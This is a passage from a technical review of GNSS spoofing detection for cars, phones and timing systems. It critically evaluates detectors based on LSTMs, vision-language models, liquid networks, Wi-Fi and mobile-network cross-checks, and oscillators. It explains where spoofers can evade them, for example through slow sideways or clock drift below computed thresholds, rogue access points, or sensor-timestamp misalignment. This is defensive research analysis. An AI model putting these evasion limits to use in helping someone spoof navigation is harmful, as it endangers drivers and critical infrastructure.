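This is weak evidence. The two sets differ by roughly 60 to 200 kilometres, and the false distance is longer for some satellites and shorter for others. At any one moment, a satellite's distances to two points a few hundred metres apart can differ by a few hundred metres at most. A receiver clock error would shift all eight distances the same way. The two turns therefore probably took place at different times, and the close relation mostly reflects the satellites' motion along their orbits.

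The team also built a detector and ran it on a Toyota Camry. An LSTM predicted the distance travelled each second, with a maximum error of 0.06 metres. Another model recognised turns from gyroscope data. During the test drives, the team replaced the true coordinates in the car's database with false ones. The detector caught all three jumps to a neighbouring street and all six wrong turns. Rahman and colleagues give an accuracy of 97.3 per cent in their abstract and summary, but nine attacks are too few to support such a precise figure.

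None of the nine was a slow drift, and the distance check would probably miss one that went sideways. If the car travels at speed $v$ and the false position slides sideways at speed $s$, the apparent distance travelled in each second grows by only

$$\sqrt{v^2 + s^2} - v \approx \frac{s^2}{2v}$$

When a car is moving at 11.2 metres per second (25 miles per hour), a spoofed position that slides sideways at 1 metre per second adds about 0.045 metres to the apparent distance travelled each second, less than the network's largest error. The position would be off by a full lane within about three seconds, but the apparent direction of travel would change by only 5°, too little to look like a turn.

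The speed reading was not independent either, because it came from a system that combines satellite and inertial data. A real radio attack might have falsified the speed along with the position. Changing only the coordinates in a database left the speed correct, which made the attacks easier to detect. Rahman and colleagues note that an ordinary speedometer could supply the speed instead.

The project's backup for driving without GNSS estimates how far the car has gone along its planned route and corrects the position at intersections. The average error was 6.23 metres with an LSTM and 3.44 metres with a Kalman filter. But the Kalman filter took its speed from the satellite receiver too, so this test does not show how well it would work during spoofing.

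### Describing the manoeuvre with a vision-language model

Some of the same researchers have since replaced the predicted distance with a description of the car's motion. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text together. The model classifies the car as driving straight, turning left, turning right or standing still, based on data from the front camera and the car's sensors. The detector raises an alarm if the satellite positions imply a different motion.

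The model works on four-second windows, each with up to twelve camera frames. A sentence in its prompt describes how the car's speed, forward acceleration and rate of rotation changed during the window. Separate software works out the manoeuvre from the satellite positions. It registers a turn when the position moves from one mapped road to another, and counts the car as moving if the positions imply a speed above 2 metres per second. For a turn, the detector reports spoofing unless the model gives the same direction as the satellite positions in at least four of the last eight frames.

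Aldeen and colleagues adapted two existing models, LLaVA-Next-Video-7B and NVILA-8B-Video. Training everything at once failed, because the image data disturbed the part of the model that reads numbers and the model tended to fix on a single cue such as a jump in speed. They therefore trained each model in three stages:

1. They trained only the part that processes images, using clips of driving, and left the language part unchanged.
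2. They froze the image part and trained the rest to describe changes in the car's speed.
3. They trained the whole model on images and sensor changes together to name the manoeuvre.

The researchers trained on 100 half-minute clips filmed in Tokyo, which they cut into about 1,000 overlapping windows. None contained spoofing. For the test, they drove their own car around Tuscaloosa, Alabama, then altered the recorded satellite positions, matching the false routes to real roads so that a map would not reveal them. They transmitted no false signals and did not alter the data from the camera or other sensors.

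| Attack | What the car does | What the false positions show | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong turn | Turns left or right | A turn in the opposite direction | 10 of 10 turns, by both models |
| Stop | Stands still | Movement | 20 of 20 windows, by both models |
| Overshoot | Drives straight on | A fixed position | 56 of 60 windows (LLaVA), 53 of 60 (NVILA) |

The overshoot results correspond to 93 and 88 per cent.

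### What an F1 of 95 per cent measures

The headline result is an F1 score of 94 to 95 per cent. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a recording contains 100 left turns and a model reports 90, of which 81 are real. Its precision is 90 per cent and its recall is 81 per cent. Its F1 score, which is high only if both are high, is about 85 per cent.

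In this study, the F1 score measures how well the models identify manoeuvres, not how well they detect spoofing. In their abstract, Aldeen and colleagues compare the trained models' F1 score with 23 to 32 per cent before training, but in their results they list those figures as accuracy and give F1 scores of 21 to 25 per cent. Guessing among four manoeuvres would be right about a quarter of the time, so the untrained models were hardly better than chance.

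The task may not need such a large model. When Aldeen and colleagues removed the camera images, the trained models were still 82 to 86 per cent accurate. A small LSTM, which they used only to choose the most informative sensors, reached an F1 of 96 per cent from speed, acceleration and rotation alone. That score may be high because the data were easier. Running the LSTM on the Tuscaloosa drives would show what the larger models add.

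Results on the overshoot attack raise the same doubt. The system first compares the speed implied by GNSS with the speed measured in the car, and calls the vision-language model only to confirm a lasting disagreement. In most of the missed windows, the model described a moving car as stopped. The speed comparison alone would probably have caught these.

The tests of attack detection were also small. Ten detections out of ten are compatible with a true miss rate as high as 26 per cent. The study does not report a false-alarm rate for genuine satellite positions, though errors in recognising manoeuvres would cause some false alarms. On ordinary driving, the LLaVA model recognised 92 per cent of left turns and 83 per cent of straight driving.

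### Calling the large model less often

Each call to the vision-language model takes about half a second on a data-centre graphics processor and needs 14 to 16 gigabytes of memory. Aldeen and colleagues therefore reuse the previous answer while speed and rotation stay steady, and call the model only when either changes noticeably. Over 3,999 windows, the system called the model 559 times, or 14 per cent. The average time per window fell accordingly:

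$$0.14 \times 467 \text{ ms} \approx 65 \text{ ms}$$

for the LLaVA model, and 73 milliseconds for NVILA. Each individual call is as slow as before and needs as much memory, so the system does not yet suit an edge system. The team suggests a smaller model or a remote server, but a server would require a reliable data link.

Slow localisation drift is outside the detector's scope. If a car is driving straight ahead one metre to the left of its reported position, the satellite positions still imply that it is driving straight ahead. Aldeen and colleagues propose calling the model at regular intervals even when nothing changes, but this would help only once the drift had altered the manoeuvre. They recommend adding lane detection or map matching for smaller errors.

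### Adding up small disagreements

Sabir, Pang and Ashraf at Beijing University of Technology designed two detectors for spoofing that slowly shifts the reported position. They describe them in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (August 2026) and *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (September 2026). Both detectors use data from *GPS-IDS*, for which Abrar, Youssef and colleagues (2024) spoofed a small self-driving rover with real radio signals in open fields. These attacks are more realistic than attacks simulated by editing coordinates, but the rover was not a road car.

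Both detectors compare two displacements, the movement between consecutive satellite positions and the movement calculated from the vehicle's own sensors:

$$\mathbf{r}_t = \Delta\mathbf{p}^{\text{GNSS}}_t - \Delta\mathbf{p}^{\text{sensors}}_t$$

Because these are vectors, comparing them captures a sideways slide in full, while comparing only distances would almost miss it. The detectors then divide the difference by its expected uncertainty to get $\boldsymbol{\eta}_t$, much as a Kalman filter's gate scales an innovation.

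If the satellite position is wrong by $\mathbf{e}_t$ and everything else is exact, the difference is

$$\mathbf{r}_t = \mathbf{e}_t - \mathbf{e}_{t-1}$$

The value $\mathbf{r}_t$ measures the change in the error since the last reading, not the size of the error. If an attacker moves the position five metres and then holds it there, $\mathbf{r}_t$ returns to zero while the position remains wrong. The detector has to identify the drift while it is happening or keep a record of it.

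The August detector looks at the last ten readings. It follows the disagreement itself, its change from one reading to the next, and the change in that change, each with its own liquid network. A liquid network is a recurrent network that adjusts how quickly it forgets. In simplified form, its memory $h$ moves towards a new value $\tilde{h}_t$ calculated from the latest evidence:

$$h_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,h_{t-1} + \lambda_t\,\tilde{h}_t, \qquad \lambda_t = 1 - e^{-\delta/\tau_t}$$

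Here $\delta$ is the time step and $\tau_t$ is a time constant that the network recalculates at every reading. The memory moves 63 per cent of the way to the new value when $\tau_t$ equals one time step and about 10 per cent when it equals ten, so a larger $\tau_t$ retains older evidence for longer.

The September detector keeps its memory for the whole drive and adds an explicit running sum:

$$a_t = \max\left(0,\; \rho\,a_{t-1} + \lVert\boldsymbol{\eta}_t\rVert^2 - m\right)$$

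The allowance $m$ is the normal level of disagreement plus a margin, and $\rho$ sets how slowly old evidence fades. If every reading exceeds the allowance by 1 and $\rho$ is 0.9, the sum reaches 6.5 after ten readings and levels off at 10, while a single excess of 1 soon fades. Another liquid network combines the sum with the current disagreement and its recent changes. The detector raises an alarm after eight suspicious readings in a row.

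The sum resembles the CUSUM in LD3, the lane-marking check, but it has no absolute reference. Its allowance therefore limits only how fast the position error can grow unnoticed, not how large it can become.

### Results of the two liquid detectors

The rover data consist of a main set of 62,042 readings, a smaller set from another location with some tree cover, and one continuous drive with two attacks. The table gives the share of normal readings that each detector wrongly flagged and the share of spoofed readings it missed. The two studies may have held back different parts of the main set for testing.

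| Test data | August: false positives | August: missed | September: false positives | September: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of the main set | 0.9% | 4.3% | 0.3% | 15.2% |
| New location | 12.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 4.6% |
| One continuous drive | 3.2% | 2.7% | 12.7% | 17.0% |

On the main set, the August detector's F1 was 95.4 per cent, compared with 94.0 to 94.8 per cent for four standard networks, including an LSTM and a transformer. At the new location, all five detectors caught nearly all the spoofed readings, but their false-positive rates were 9 to 13 per cent, and three of the standard networks had higher F1 scores than the August detector. On the continuous drive, the August detector flagged one attack after four readings and the other after three.

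Much of this performance does not depend on how the disagreement develops. When Sabir and colleagues removed the disagreement and its changes from the August detector's inputs, the F1 score on the main set fell only to 92.8 per cent. The remaining inputs included measures of signal quality, which may partly reflect the equipment and places used in the rover experiments.

The running sum matters much more in the September design. Without it, the detector found 12 per cent of spoofed readings in the main set instead of 85 per cent, and the average delay rose from 3.5 to 166 seconds. The complete detector had a false-positive rate of 0.3 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for an LSTM given the same evidence, though the LSTM reacted faster.

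On the continuous drive, a conventional Kalman-filter detector did better overall than Sabir and colleagues' September design. Both detected the two attacks, but the Kalman-filter detector took an average of 25.5 seconds and raised no false alarms, while the September design took 35 seconds and raised two false alarms in only 231 normal readings. The sample is very small, but the added complexity brought no clear benefit on this drive.

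### False alarms per hour

A false-positive rate of 1 per cent sounds low, but a detector makes many checks. One check every four seconds is 900 an hour, which gives

$$900 \times 0.01 = 9$$

false alarms an hour. At the same pace, the September detector's rates would give about 2 an hour on the main set, 12 at the new location and 114 on the continuous drive. If the detector checks more often, the totals could be higher.

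Requiring several suspicious checks in a row helps, but often less than it would if errors were independent. With independent errors, two false positives in a row would occur with probability $0.01^2$, or about once every 11 hours of driving. In practice, whatever causes one false positive, such as trees above the road, usually lasts longer than one check. Suppose half of all false positives are followed by another. The nine false positives an hour then form about 4.5 episodes, and roughly 2.3 of those last at least two checks. The September detector raised its two false alarms even though it required eight suspicious readings in a row.

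Attacks are also rare, which makes most alarms false. Suppose one check in 10,000 takes place during an attack and the detector catches 95 per cent of these, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The probability that an alarm is genuine is then

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.009$$

or less than 1 per cent. F1 scores from test sets hide this problem. About a quarter of the readings in the main rover set are spoofed, and with that share this detector's F1 would be 96 per cent. With one spoofed check in 10,000, the same detector would have an F1 of about 2 per cent.

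The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how the car responds to them. If a car stopped in its lane at every alarm, as it does with LD3, even one false alarm an hour would be dangerous. On the ESA test bench, a false alarm made the system discard three genuine Galileo signals, but enough others remained that the position estimate lost little accuracy. A detector with a fairly high false-positive rate can therefore be useful if its alarms only reduce the weight of satellite data for a few seconds.

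A detector making 900 checks an hour would need a false-positive rate of about one in 900,000 to limit false alarms to one in 1,000 hours. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that it meets this target would take about 3,000 hours of driving, or 2.7 million checks, with no false alarms. The August detector's test on the main set had 10,813 checks.

### New roads, vehicles and attacks

The way researchers split data between training and testing can make a detector look much better than it is. Abrar and colleagues assigned individual readings at random, so nearly identical readings from the same moment of a drive could end up in both. Their best classifiers reached F1 scores of 95 to 97 per cent. Sabir and colleagues rebuilt several of these classifiers and kept each stretch of driving entirely in training or entirely in testing. The average F1 across the three rover sets was then 68 to 79 per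 cent, though some of the drop may come from differences in the rebuilt inputs. One classifier flagged every normal reading in at least one set.

The ESA team trained and tested on separate laps of the same three routes. Aldeen and colleagues set a harder test by moving from Tokyo to Tuscaloosa, with a different camera, different signs and traffic on the other side of the road. The models still classified manoeuvres with 95 per cent accuracy, probably because a turn changes a car's speed and rotation in much the same way in both cities.

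The August liquid detector had a different problem at a new location. Normal readings scored higher there, so more of them crossed the fixed threshold and caused false alarms. Spoofed readings still almost always scored higher than normal ones, so recalibrating on some normal driving at the new site might remove most of the false alarms. However, this near-perfect separation may be misleading because the normal and spoofed readings there came from separate recording sessions, which could have differed in other ways.

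The September detector's false-positive rate also varies with retraining. When Sabir and colleagues trained it five times from different random starting points, the rate at the new location averaged 2.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points. They expect that a different vehicle or set of sensors would require new thresholds. Neither liquid detector has results from a road car.

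The Alabama LSTM and the vision-language model learn only from normal driving, so they need no examples of attacks, but they can detect only attacks that disturb the distance or manoeuvre they check. The liquid detectors and the ESA classifier learn from labelled attacks and may rely on traits of their training signals that new kinds of attack may not share. The ESA classifier did equally well against a less conspicuous version of its simulated attacks, but the same simulator produced both versions. An attacker who knows how a detector works can also shape the false signal to fool it.

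## Checking position and time against Wi-Fi, mobile networks and other clocks

A detector that uses only a car's own motion cannot determine where the car is on the map. In towns, phones and cars also receive signals from Wi-Fi access points and mobile-phone masts, and databases list the locations of many of them. These signals can provide an absolute position reference where a road has no lane markings or laser map. Between 2023 and 2025, Wenjie Liu and Panos Papadimitratos at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm published three detectors that use such signals to check position, but not time. An attack can also shift a receiver's clock without changing its position, and detecting that usually requires another clock.

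### Satellites that disagree with one another

Engineers developed receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) to catch faulty satellites, using only the satellite signals themselves. A fifth satellite adds an equation to the four that a receiver needs, without adding an unknown, so the receiver can check whether all five fit one solution. It computes a residual for each satellite:

$$r_i = \rho_i - \lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{s}_i \rVert - c\,\hat{b}$$

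A residual is the gap between the measured pseudorange and the one the solution implies. If one of five ranges is wrong by 100 metres, usually no position fits all five and the residuals grow. To identify the faulty satellite, the receiver needs a sixth, so that it can leave out each one in turn and still test the other five.

Suppose a spoofer forges every signal to match one false position $\mathbf{x}'$ and one false clock error $b'$. Each measured range becomes $\lVert \mathbf{x}' - \mathbf{s}_i \rVert + c\,b'$, so the receiver solves for $\mathbf{x}'$ and $b'$, and every residual is zero apart from noise. RAIM detects errors only when they make the ranges inconsistent with each other, so it does not detect this attack.

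*GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (Argo, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) lists RAIM as unavailable on smartphones and reports that Android has no built-in defence against spoofing, although apps can read the raw satellite measurements. Some phones may still make a rough comparison with other signals. In one experiment reviewed there, three phones mostly ignored a false position 144 kilometres away. The experimenters suspected that genuine signals on a second frequency, or a position from Wi-Fi or the mobile network, had protected them. Phones were much more vulnerable when the same team tested 18 models, jamming them first and placing the false position only 12 kilometres away.

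### Many positions from many subsets

Liu and Papadimitratos (2024), in *Extending RAIM with a Gaussian Mixture of Opportunistic Information*, added ground transmitters to the test without assuming that those were genuine. The software first forms every subset of satellites large enough to give a position, and then does the same for access points and masts. A subset of ground transmitters needs only three members, because the phone estimates their distances mainly from signal strength, which does not depend on its clock. With $J$ transmitters of one kind and a minimum of $n$, the number of subsets is

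$$\sum_{i=n}^{J} \binom{J}{i}$$

Eight satellites give 163 subsets, and six access points give 42. Each subset yields its own position.

These positions are noisy, especially those from Wi-Fi, so the software smooths them. For each subset, it fits a simple curve through the recent positions, giving more weight to newer ones. The curve must also stay close to the path calculated from the device's measured speed and acceleration.

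Each smoothed position $\hat{\mathbf{p}}_l$ then gets a standard deviation $\sigma_l$, which the software takes from the geometry of the transmitters or from the scatter around the curve. Averaging the resulting bell curves over all $L$ subsets gives a Gaussian mixture:

$$f(\mathbf{p}) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{1}{\sigma_l\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{(\mathbf{p}-\hat{\mathbf{p}}_l)^2}{2\sigma_l^2}\right)$$

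The mixture is high where many subsets agree. The detector evaluates the mixture at the position the satellite receiver reports and raises an alarm if the value is below a threshold. The position where the mixture is highest then replaces the reported one.

For example, suppose ten subsets each give a position estimate along a line, with a standard deviation of 5 metres. Eight estimates are near the phone's true position and two are 60 metres away. The mixture density is about 0.064 at the true position and 0.016 at the false one, so a threshold of 0.03 accepts the true position and rejects the false one.

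### How many subsets have to be genuine

The mixture works like a vote, and Liu and Papadimitratos derive when the true position wins. If the false signals do not agree with each other, five genuine satellites or four genuine access points are enough, which is one more than a position requires in each case.

If the attacker makes all the false signals point to one position, the genuine subsets must outnumber the subsets that support it. Some of those false subsets can include genuine signals, because a well-chosen false position can fit up to three genuine satellite ranges. With eight satellites, two of them forged, the formula gives 22 genuine subsets and 6 false ones. With three forged, it gives 6 genuine and 22 false, so the guarantee no longer holds.

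Ground transmitters add votes for the true position, but perhaps too few. If an attacker forges the signals of all eight satellites, 163 subsets of satellites agree on the false position, and the 42 subsets from six genuine access points cannot outvote them. Outvoting them would take eight access points, which give 219 subsets. Twenty satellites produce more than a million subsets, too many for a phone to process every second, so Liu and Papadimitratos plan to use only a sample. Giving satellites, Wi-Fi and masts equal weight, however many subsets each produces, would probably help more than sampling against a spoofer who forges every satellite's signal.

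The test did not include that attack. Liu and Papadimitratos recorded a 17-minute walk through Kista, a district of Stockholm, with a Pixel 4 XL phone, then altered the recorded ranges of two satellites. The false position moved up to 145 metres away and back over 130 seconds. They also added false signal readings from three simulated rogue access points. The detector caught more than 90 per cent of the spoofed readings while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of normal ones. Its detection rate was over 60 per cent higher than with a Kalman filter using inertial data, and 10 to 15 per cent higher than with a method that combines already computed positions.

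The experiment did not include plain RAIM as a baseline, although RAIM can handle two bad satellites if enough others are in view. The results therefore do not show how much the ground transmitters contributed.

### From simulated networks to phones under real spoofing

Android gives apps a finished network position more readily than distances to individual transmitters. Liu and Papadimitratos (2023), in *Probabilistic Detection of GNSS Spoofing using Opportunistic Information*, had already designed a detector for such positions. It smooths the satellite, Wi-Fi and mobile-network positions separately, using the same kind of motion constraint, and estimates the uncertainty of each from its recent errors. It then multiplies the three bell curves instead of averaging them, which gives a fused position

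$$\mu = \sigma^2 \sum_m \frac{\mu_m}{\sigma_m^2}, \qquad \frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_m \frac{1}{\sigma_m^2}$$

in which precise sources count for more. The detector raises an alarm when the reported satellite position is too unlikely under this fused estimate. It then leaves that position out of its later calculations, so a rejected position cannot pull the estimate away. Satellite positions that pass do remain in the estimate, and a slow drift can therefore shift it somewhat. But the network positions do not follow the drift, so the disagreement keeps growing.

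The 2023 tests used recorded car journeys, simulated network positions and simulated attacks modelled on FusionRipper. With network positions alone, the detector caught 93 to 97 per cent of readings that were 5 to 10 metres wrong. With motion sensors alone it caught at most 70 per cent, and adding them to network positions improved the result by only about 1.5 per cent. When the false position was more than 5 metres off, the detector took less than half a second on average to detect the attack, excluding attacks it missed.

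Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information*, replaced the fixed threshold with an anomaly detector that learns from normal data. They tested it against real radio attacks using four Android phones mounted in a vehicle at the 2024 Jammertest, the annual exercise on Andøya. They also repeated the simulated test with 20 per cent of the network positions missing.

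| | Simulated networks and attacks | Phones under real spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| Time between network positions | 1 s | typically 3 to 10 s |
| Spoofed readings detected, network positions only | 81–96% | 36–54% |
| The same for a simpler network comparison | 63–87% | 33–57% |
| Median error of the spoofed satellite position | 22 m | 170 m |
| Median error of the replacement position, all sensors | 1.9 m | 36 m |
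| Mean error of the replacement position, all sensors | 2.9 m | 261 m |

The detection rates apply at false-positive rates of 5 to 15 per cent. On the real phones, the new method was no better than the simple comparison until it also used the motion sensors, which raised its detection rate by up to 32 per cent. It was faster than the Kalman and particle filters, which took as long as 5 to 12 seconds.

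These figures are for individual readings, so a detection rate of 54 per cent does not mean that 46 per cent of attacks went unnoticed. But at one reading a second, a false-positive rate of 5 per cent means 180 false alarms an hour. A usable phone app would have to combine successive alarms, and Liu and Papadimitratos did not study how to do this.

### Rogue access points, sparse coverage and privacy

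The 2023 and 2025 detectors assume that network positions are genuine, though an attacker may jam the signals used to find them. A rogue access point breaks this assumption if it copies the identifier of one in another district, because the phone then looks up the wrong location. An attacker who forges both positions has to make the false network position move with the false satellite position. This is harder than forging either one alone, but the two need to match only to within the network position's normal error, which was often tens of metres on the phones.

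Wi-Fi and mobile network positioning also depend partly on GNSS. Databases of Wi-Fi access points rely largely on GNSS positions reported by phones, so prolonged spoofing in one area could corrupt the entries there. Mobile masts often take their time from GNSS, so an attack on their clocks can also shift positions that the network calculates from signal arrival times, though not those based on signal strength.

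Network coverage explains much of the difference between the two columns of the table. The Andøya tests took place around a village with few transmitters. During long gaps in the network positions, the detector often failed to detect the attack or recover the true position. A few very large errors raised the mean far above the median.

Checking position against networks regularly also reduces privacy. A phone usually gets a network position by sending a list of nearby transmitters to a location service, and doing this every few seconds would give the service a detailed record of the user's movements. Storing the database for a region on the phone avoids this but uses space and needs updates. Argo and colleagues describe a related idea, pooling measurements from many phones to detect interference and locate its source. Federated learning, in which phones share updates to a model but keep their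 data, could protect users' privacy. Sharing measurements is also a security risk. In simulations that Argo and colleagues review, measurements from one spoofed phone shifted the positions of other phones that used them to improve their accuracy.

### Microseconds and milliseconds

How much a timing error matters depends on what the clock is for. A clock used to measure distance by radio has to be accurate to billionths of a second. One used to synchronize a camera with a laser scanner can be far less accurate, because the objects those sensors observe move much more slowly than light.

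| Timing error | Error in a radio distance | Distance travelled at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 microsecond | 300 m | 0.03 mm |
| 1 millisecond | 300 km | 3 cm |
| 100 milliseconds | 30,000 km | 3 m |

Baweja (2026), in *A Conditional Timing Protection Level*, analysed a real radio attack recorded at the 2024 Jammertest, in which the receiver's time shifted by about 1.01 milliseconds. Power grids and mobile networks often need time to within a microsecond, so this error was about a thousand times too large, though it would have little effect on a car's perception software.

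Larger errors also happen, sometimes by accident. Argo and colleagues report that at a navigation conference in Portland in 2017, a signal simulator that its operators had not terminated properly gave phones within about ten metres the wrong date or time.

### Effects of false timestamps on perception

A satellite receiver can set a LiDAR's clock through a cable by sending an electrical pulse at the start of each second, then a message identifying that second. The test car described in *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020) distributes these signals to its computer, LiDAR and inertial sensors. If the receiver sends a false time but the camera runs on a separate clock, the software pairs pictures with laser scans from a different moment. At 30 metres per second, a mismatch of 100 milliseconds creates a 3-metre difference between an object's position in the picture and in the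 scan.

Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, measured the effect of timing mismatches between sensors. Their attack, DejaVu, uses the car's internal network rather than satellite signals. The attacker disturbs the shared clock, changes timestamps or resends old sensor data as new. The fusion software matches camera frames to laser scans by timestamp, not content.

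In most tests, the researchers gave trained networks delayed data from recorded drives. They scored object detection by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a detector finds most objects and reports few that aren't there. The table shows the results for MVXNet, a network that combines camera and LiDAR data, on the KITTI dataset, where one LiDAR frame lasts about 100 milliseconds.

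| LiDAR delay | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 87.6 | 73.2 |
| One frame | 9.7 | 34.2 | 32.9 |

Delaying the camera had almost no effect, which suggests that the network takes an object's position mainly from the LiDAR. A newer network, BEVFusion, was somewhat more robust on another dataset. Its score for cars fell from 88.8 to 30.5 when the LiDAR lagged by one frame, and fell by 7.4 per cent when the camera lagged by one frame.

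The scoring exaggerates the collapse. KITTI's usual rule counts a car as found only if the predicted and true boxes overlap by at least 70 per cent. For a car four metres long, a shift of 0.7 metres along its length is enough to fail. A car with a relative speed of 7 metres per second moves that far in 100 milliseconds. MVXNet probably still detected many of the cars scored as missed, but placed them slightly behind their true positions. Misplacing a car is less alarming than missing it entirely, but an error of several metres at motorway speed could still cause a crash.

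A network that tracks objects from frame to frame depended more on the camera. A camera delay of three frames cut its tracking accuracy by 73 per cent. When both sensors lagged by the same five frames, accuracy fell by only 1.4 per cent, but random delays in both cut it by 60.5 per cent. An equal delay preserves the order of events and the match between the sensors, but the data are still out of date. BEVFusion's score for cars fell to 9.6 when both sensors lagged by one frame, probably because its detections matched a scene that had already changed.

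Putting all sensors on one clock does not fully protect them either. Shahriar and colleagues made the shared clock jump backwards on a test network of small computers that replayed recorded drives. The camera and LiDAR computers stopped sending data and recovered at slightly different moments, and the software then combined mismatched data. A sudden jump in GNSS time might have the same effect in a car whose shared clock follows GNSS, but the study did not test this.

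The team also ran the driving software Autoware in a simulator and fed it old LiDAR data with new timestamps. In one run the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. No test used a real car.

As a defence, the researchers trained a detector on normal data to recognise how well camera and LiDAR features usually match. When the timing was off by a constant amount, the detector gave an attacked sample a higher score than a normal one about 97 to 99 per cent of the time. When the error was random, the figure was 88 to 92 per cent, because some camera and LiDAR pairs still happened to match.

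A simpler protection against satellite interference is to align the sensors without GNSS. They only have to share a clock, even if it shows the wrong time. *Open-Source LiDAR Time Synchronization System by Mimicking GNSS-clock* (2021) describes a small microcontroller that imitates a satellite receiver's pulses and messages so that a LiDAR and an IMU run on the same local time. A false satellite time cannot misalign sensors connected this way, although DejaVu's attacks from inside the car's network still could.

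### Comparing satellite time with network time

A connected device can ask a server for the time. It notes when it sends the request ($t_1$) and when the answer arrives ($t_4$), and the server reports when it received the request ($t_2$) and replied ($t_3$). The device estimates how far its clock is behind the server's as

$$\theta = \frac{(t_2 - t_1) + (t_3 - t_4)}{2}$$

This estimate is exact if both messages took equally long. If an attacker delays only one of them, the estimate is wrong by half the added delay. The error cannot exceed half the total travel time, so a device can limit it by rejecting slow answers.

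*Time Synchronization of TESLA-enabled GNSS Receivers* (2024) describes Network Time Security, which adds authentication to this exchange of time messages. It lets a receiver verify who wrote the messages, but not that they arrived without extra delay. The paper warns against using the unauthenticated exchange to set the clock a receiver uses to check authenticated satellite messages. If that clock is behind, the receiver could accept a message forged with a key that had already been published.

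If the messages take 40 milliseconds in total, the error is at most 20 milliseconds. That is accurate enough to detect a wrong date, or a time shift that would misplace an object moving at 30 metres per second by more than 60 centimetres. It is useless for radio ranging, because a radio signal travels 6,000 kilometres in 20 milliseconds.

### How long an oscillator can hold the time

For finer checks, or without a connection, a device can compare satellite time with its own oscillator. No oscillator runs at exactly the right frequency, and the frequency itself changes with age and temperature. Ignoring random noise, its time error after $t$ seconds is

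$$x(t) = x_0 + y\,t + \tfrac{1}{2}D\,t^2$$

where $x_0$ is the initial error, $y$ is the relative frequency error and $D$ is the rate at which that frequency error changes.

*GNSS Spoofing Detection in TDD Networks* (2026) checks satellite time against an oscillator in mobile networks where masts and phones take turns on the same frequency, which requires precise timing. A rubidium atomic oscillator with a frequency error of $10^{-11}$ gains or loses 36 nanoseconds in an hour. The paper suggests a warning if the oscillator and satellite time drift apart by 50 nanoseconds in that time. Oven-heated quartz oscillators are less stable, so it recommends comparing them with satellite time every five to ten minutes.

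With a constant error of $10^{-11}$, the rubidium oscillator could run alone for about 28 hours before it was a microsecond off. The much cheaper quartz oscillator in the receiver that Baweja analysed drifted by 27 nanoseconds a second, so it would be a microsecond off, too much for a mobile network, after 37 seconds. It could still keep a car's sensors aligned for days, because it would take more than four days to drift by 10 milliseconds, the time in which a car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 30 centimetres.

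Measuring the oscillator's drift beforehand and subtracting it reduces the timing error. For a receiver that has detected an attack and now relies on its oscillator, Baweja adds about 111 nanoseconds of error that the receiver's own comparison would miss to the oscillator's remaining uncertainty, which grows from 2.8 nanoseconds after one second to about 350 after a minute. Allowing for one standard deviation of oscillator error, the total after a minute is 458 nanoseconds, with a plausible range of 223 to 1,205. Allowing for five, it is 1,844 nanoseconds, too much for a system that needs microsecond accuracy. Baweja estimated these totals from the oscillator's behaviour and did not check them against an independent clock.

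### Why a slow time drift escapes

During the recorded attack, the receiver reported that its time was accurate to 51 nanoseconds or better, but it was wrong by 1.01 milliseconds. Its computed position hardly changed. An equal delay on all satellite signals goes into the clock term $b$, so it leaves no residual for RAIM to detect.

Comparing satellite time with the receiver's clock should reveal the shift, but many receivers continuously correct that clock to match the satellites. The clock then follows the false time, and the comparison shows only the latest change, just as the liquid detectors saw only the latest change in a car's position error. Baweja tested a cumulative sum like the one that LD3 uses for lane position. Each reading adds $z - k$ to it, where $k$ is the allowance for normal noise and

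$$z = \frac{\dot r\,\Delta t}{\sigma}$$

Here $\dot r$ is the rate of the false drift, $\Delta t$ is the time between readings and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. If $z$ is no larger than $k$, a steady drift never makes the sum grow. The fastest drift that can escape is therefore

$$\dot r = \frac{k\,\sigma}{\Delta t} = \frac{0.5 \times 22.1\ \text{ns}}{1\ \text{s}} \approx 11\ \text{ns/s}$$

At that rate, the time is wrong by about 955 microseconds after a day, and the error can keep growing. A smaller allowance lowers the limit but causes more false alarms. Drone swarms face an equivalent limit for position when all members share a slowly growing error.

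The limit matters little for a car's perception, since a drift of 11 nanoseconds a second would take 105 days to reach 100 milliseconds. It matters much more for mobile networks and power grids, where the timing error would exceed a microsecond in about a minute and a half.

The recorded attack does not show a drift slower than the limit, although Baweja presents it as confirmation of the limit because the cumulative sum raised its alarm only after 993 microseconds of error. About four minutes before the attack was complete, the error was at most 3.7 microseconds, so it then grew by more than 4 microseconds a second on average, several hundred times the limit. The alarm probably came late because most of the error appeared almost at once. The argument for the limit is based on arithmetic and does not depend on the recording.

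Another check did give early warning. If a receiver stands still and knows its position, each satellite yields its own estimate of the clock error:

$$b_i = \frac{\rho_i - \lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{s}_i \rVert}{c}$$

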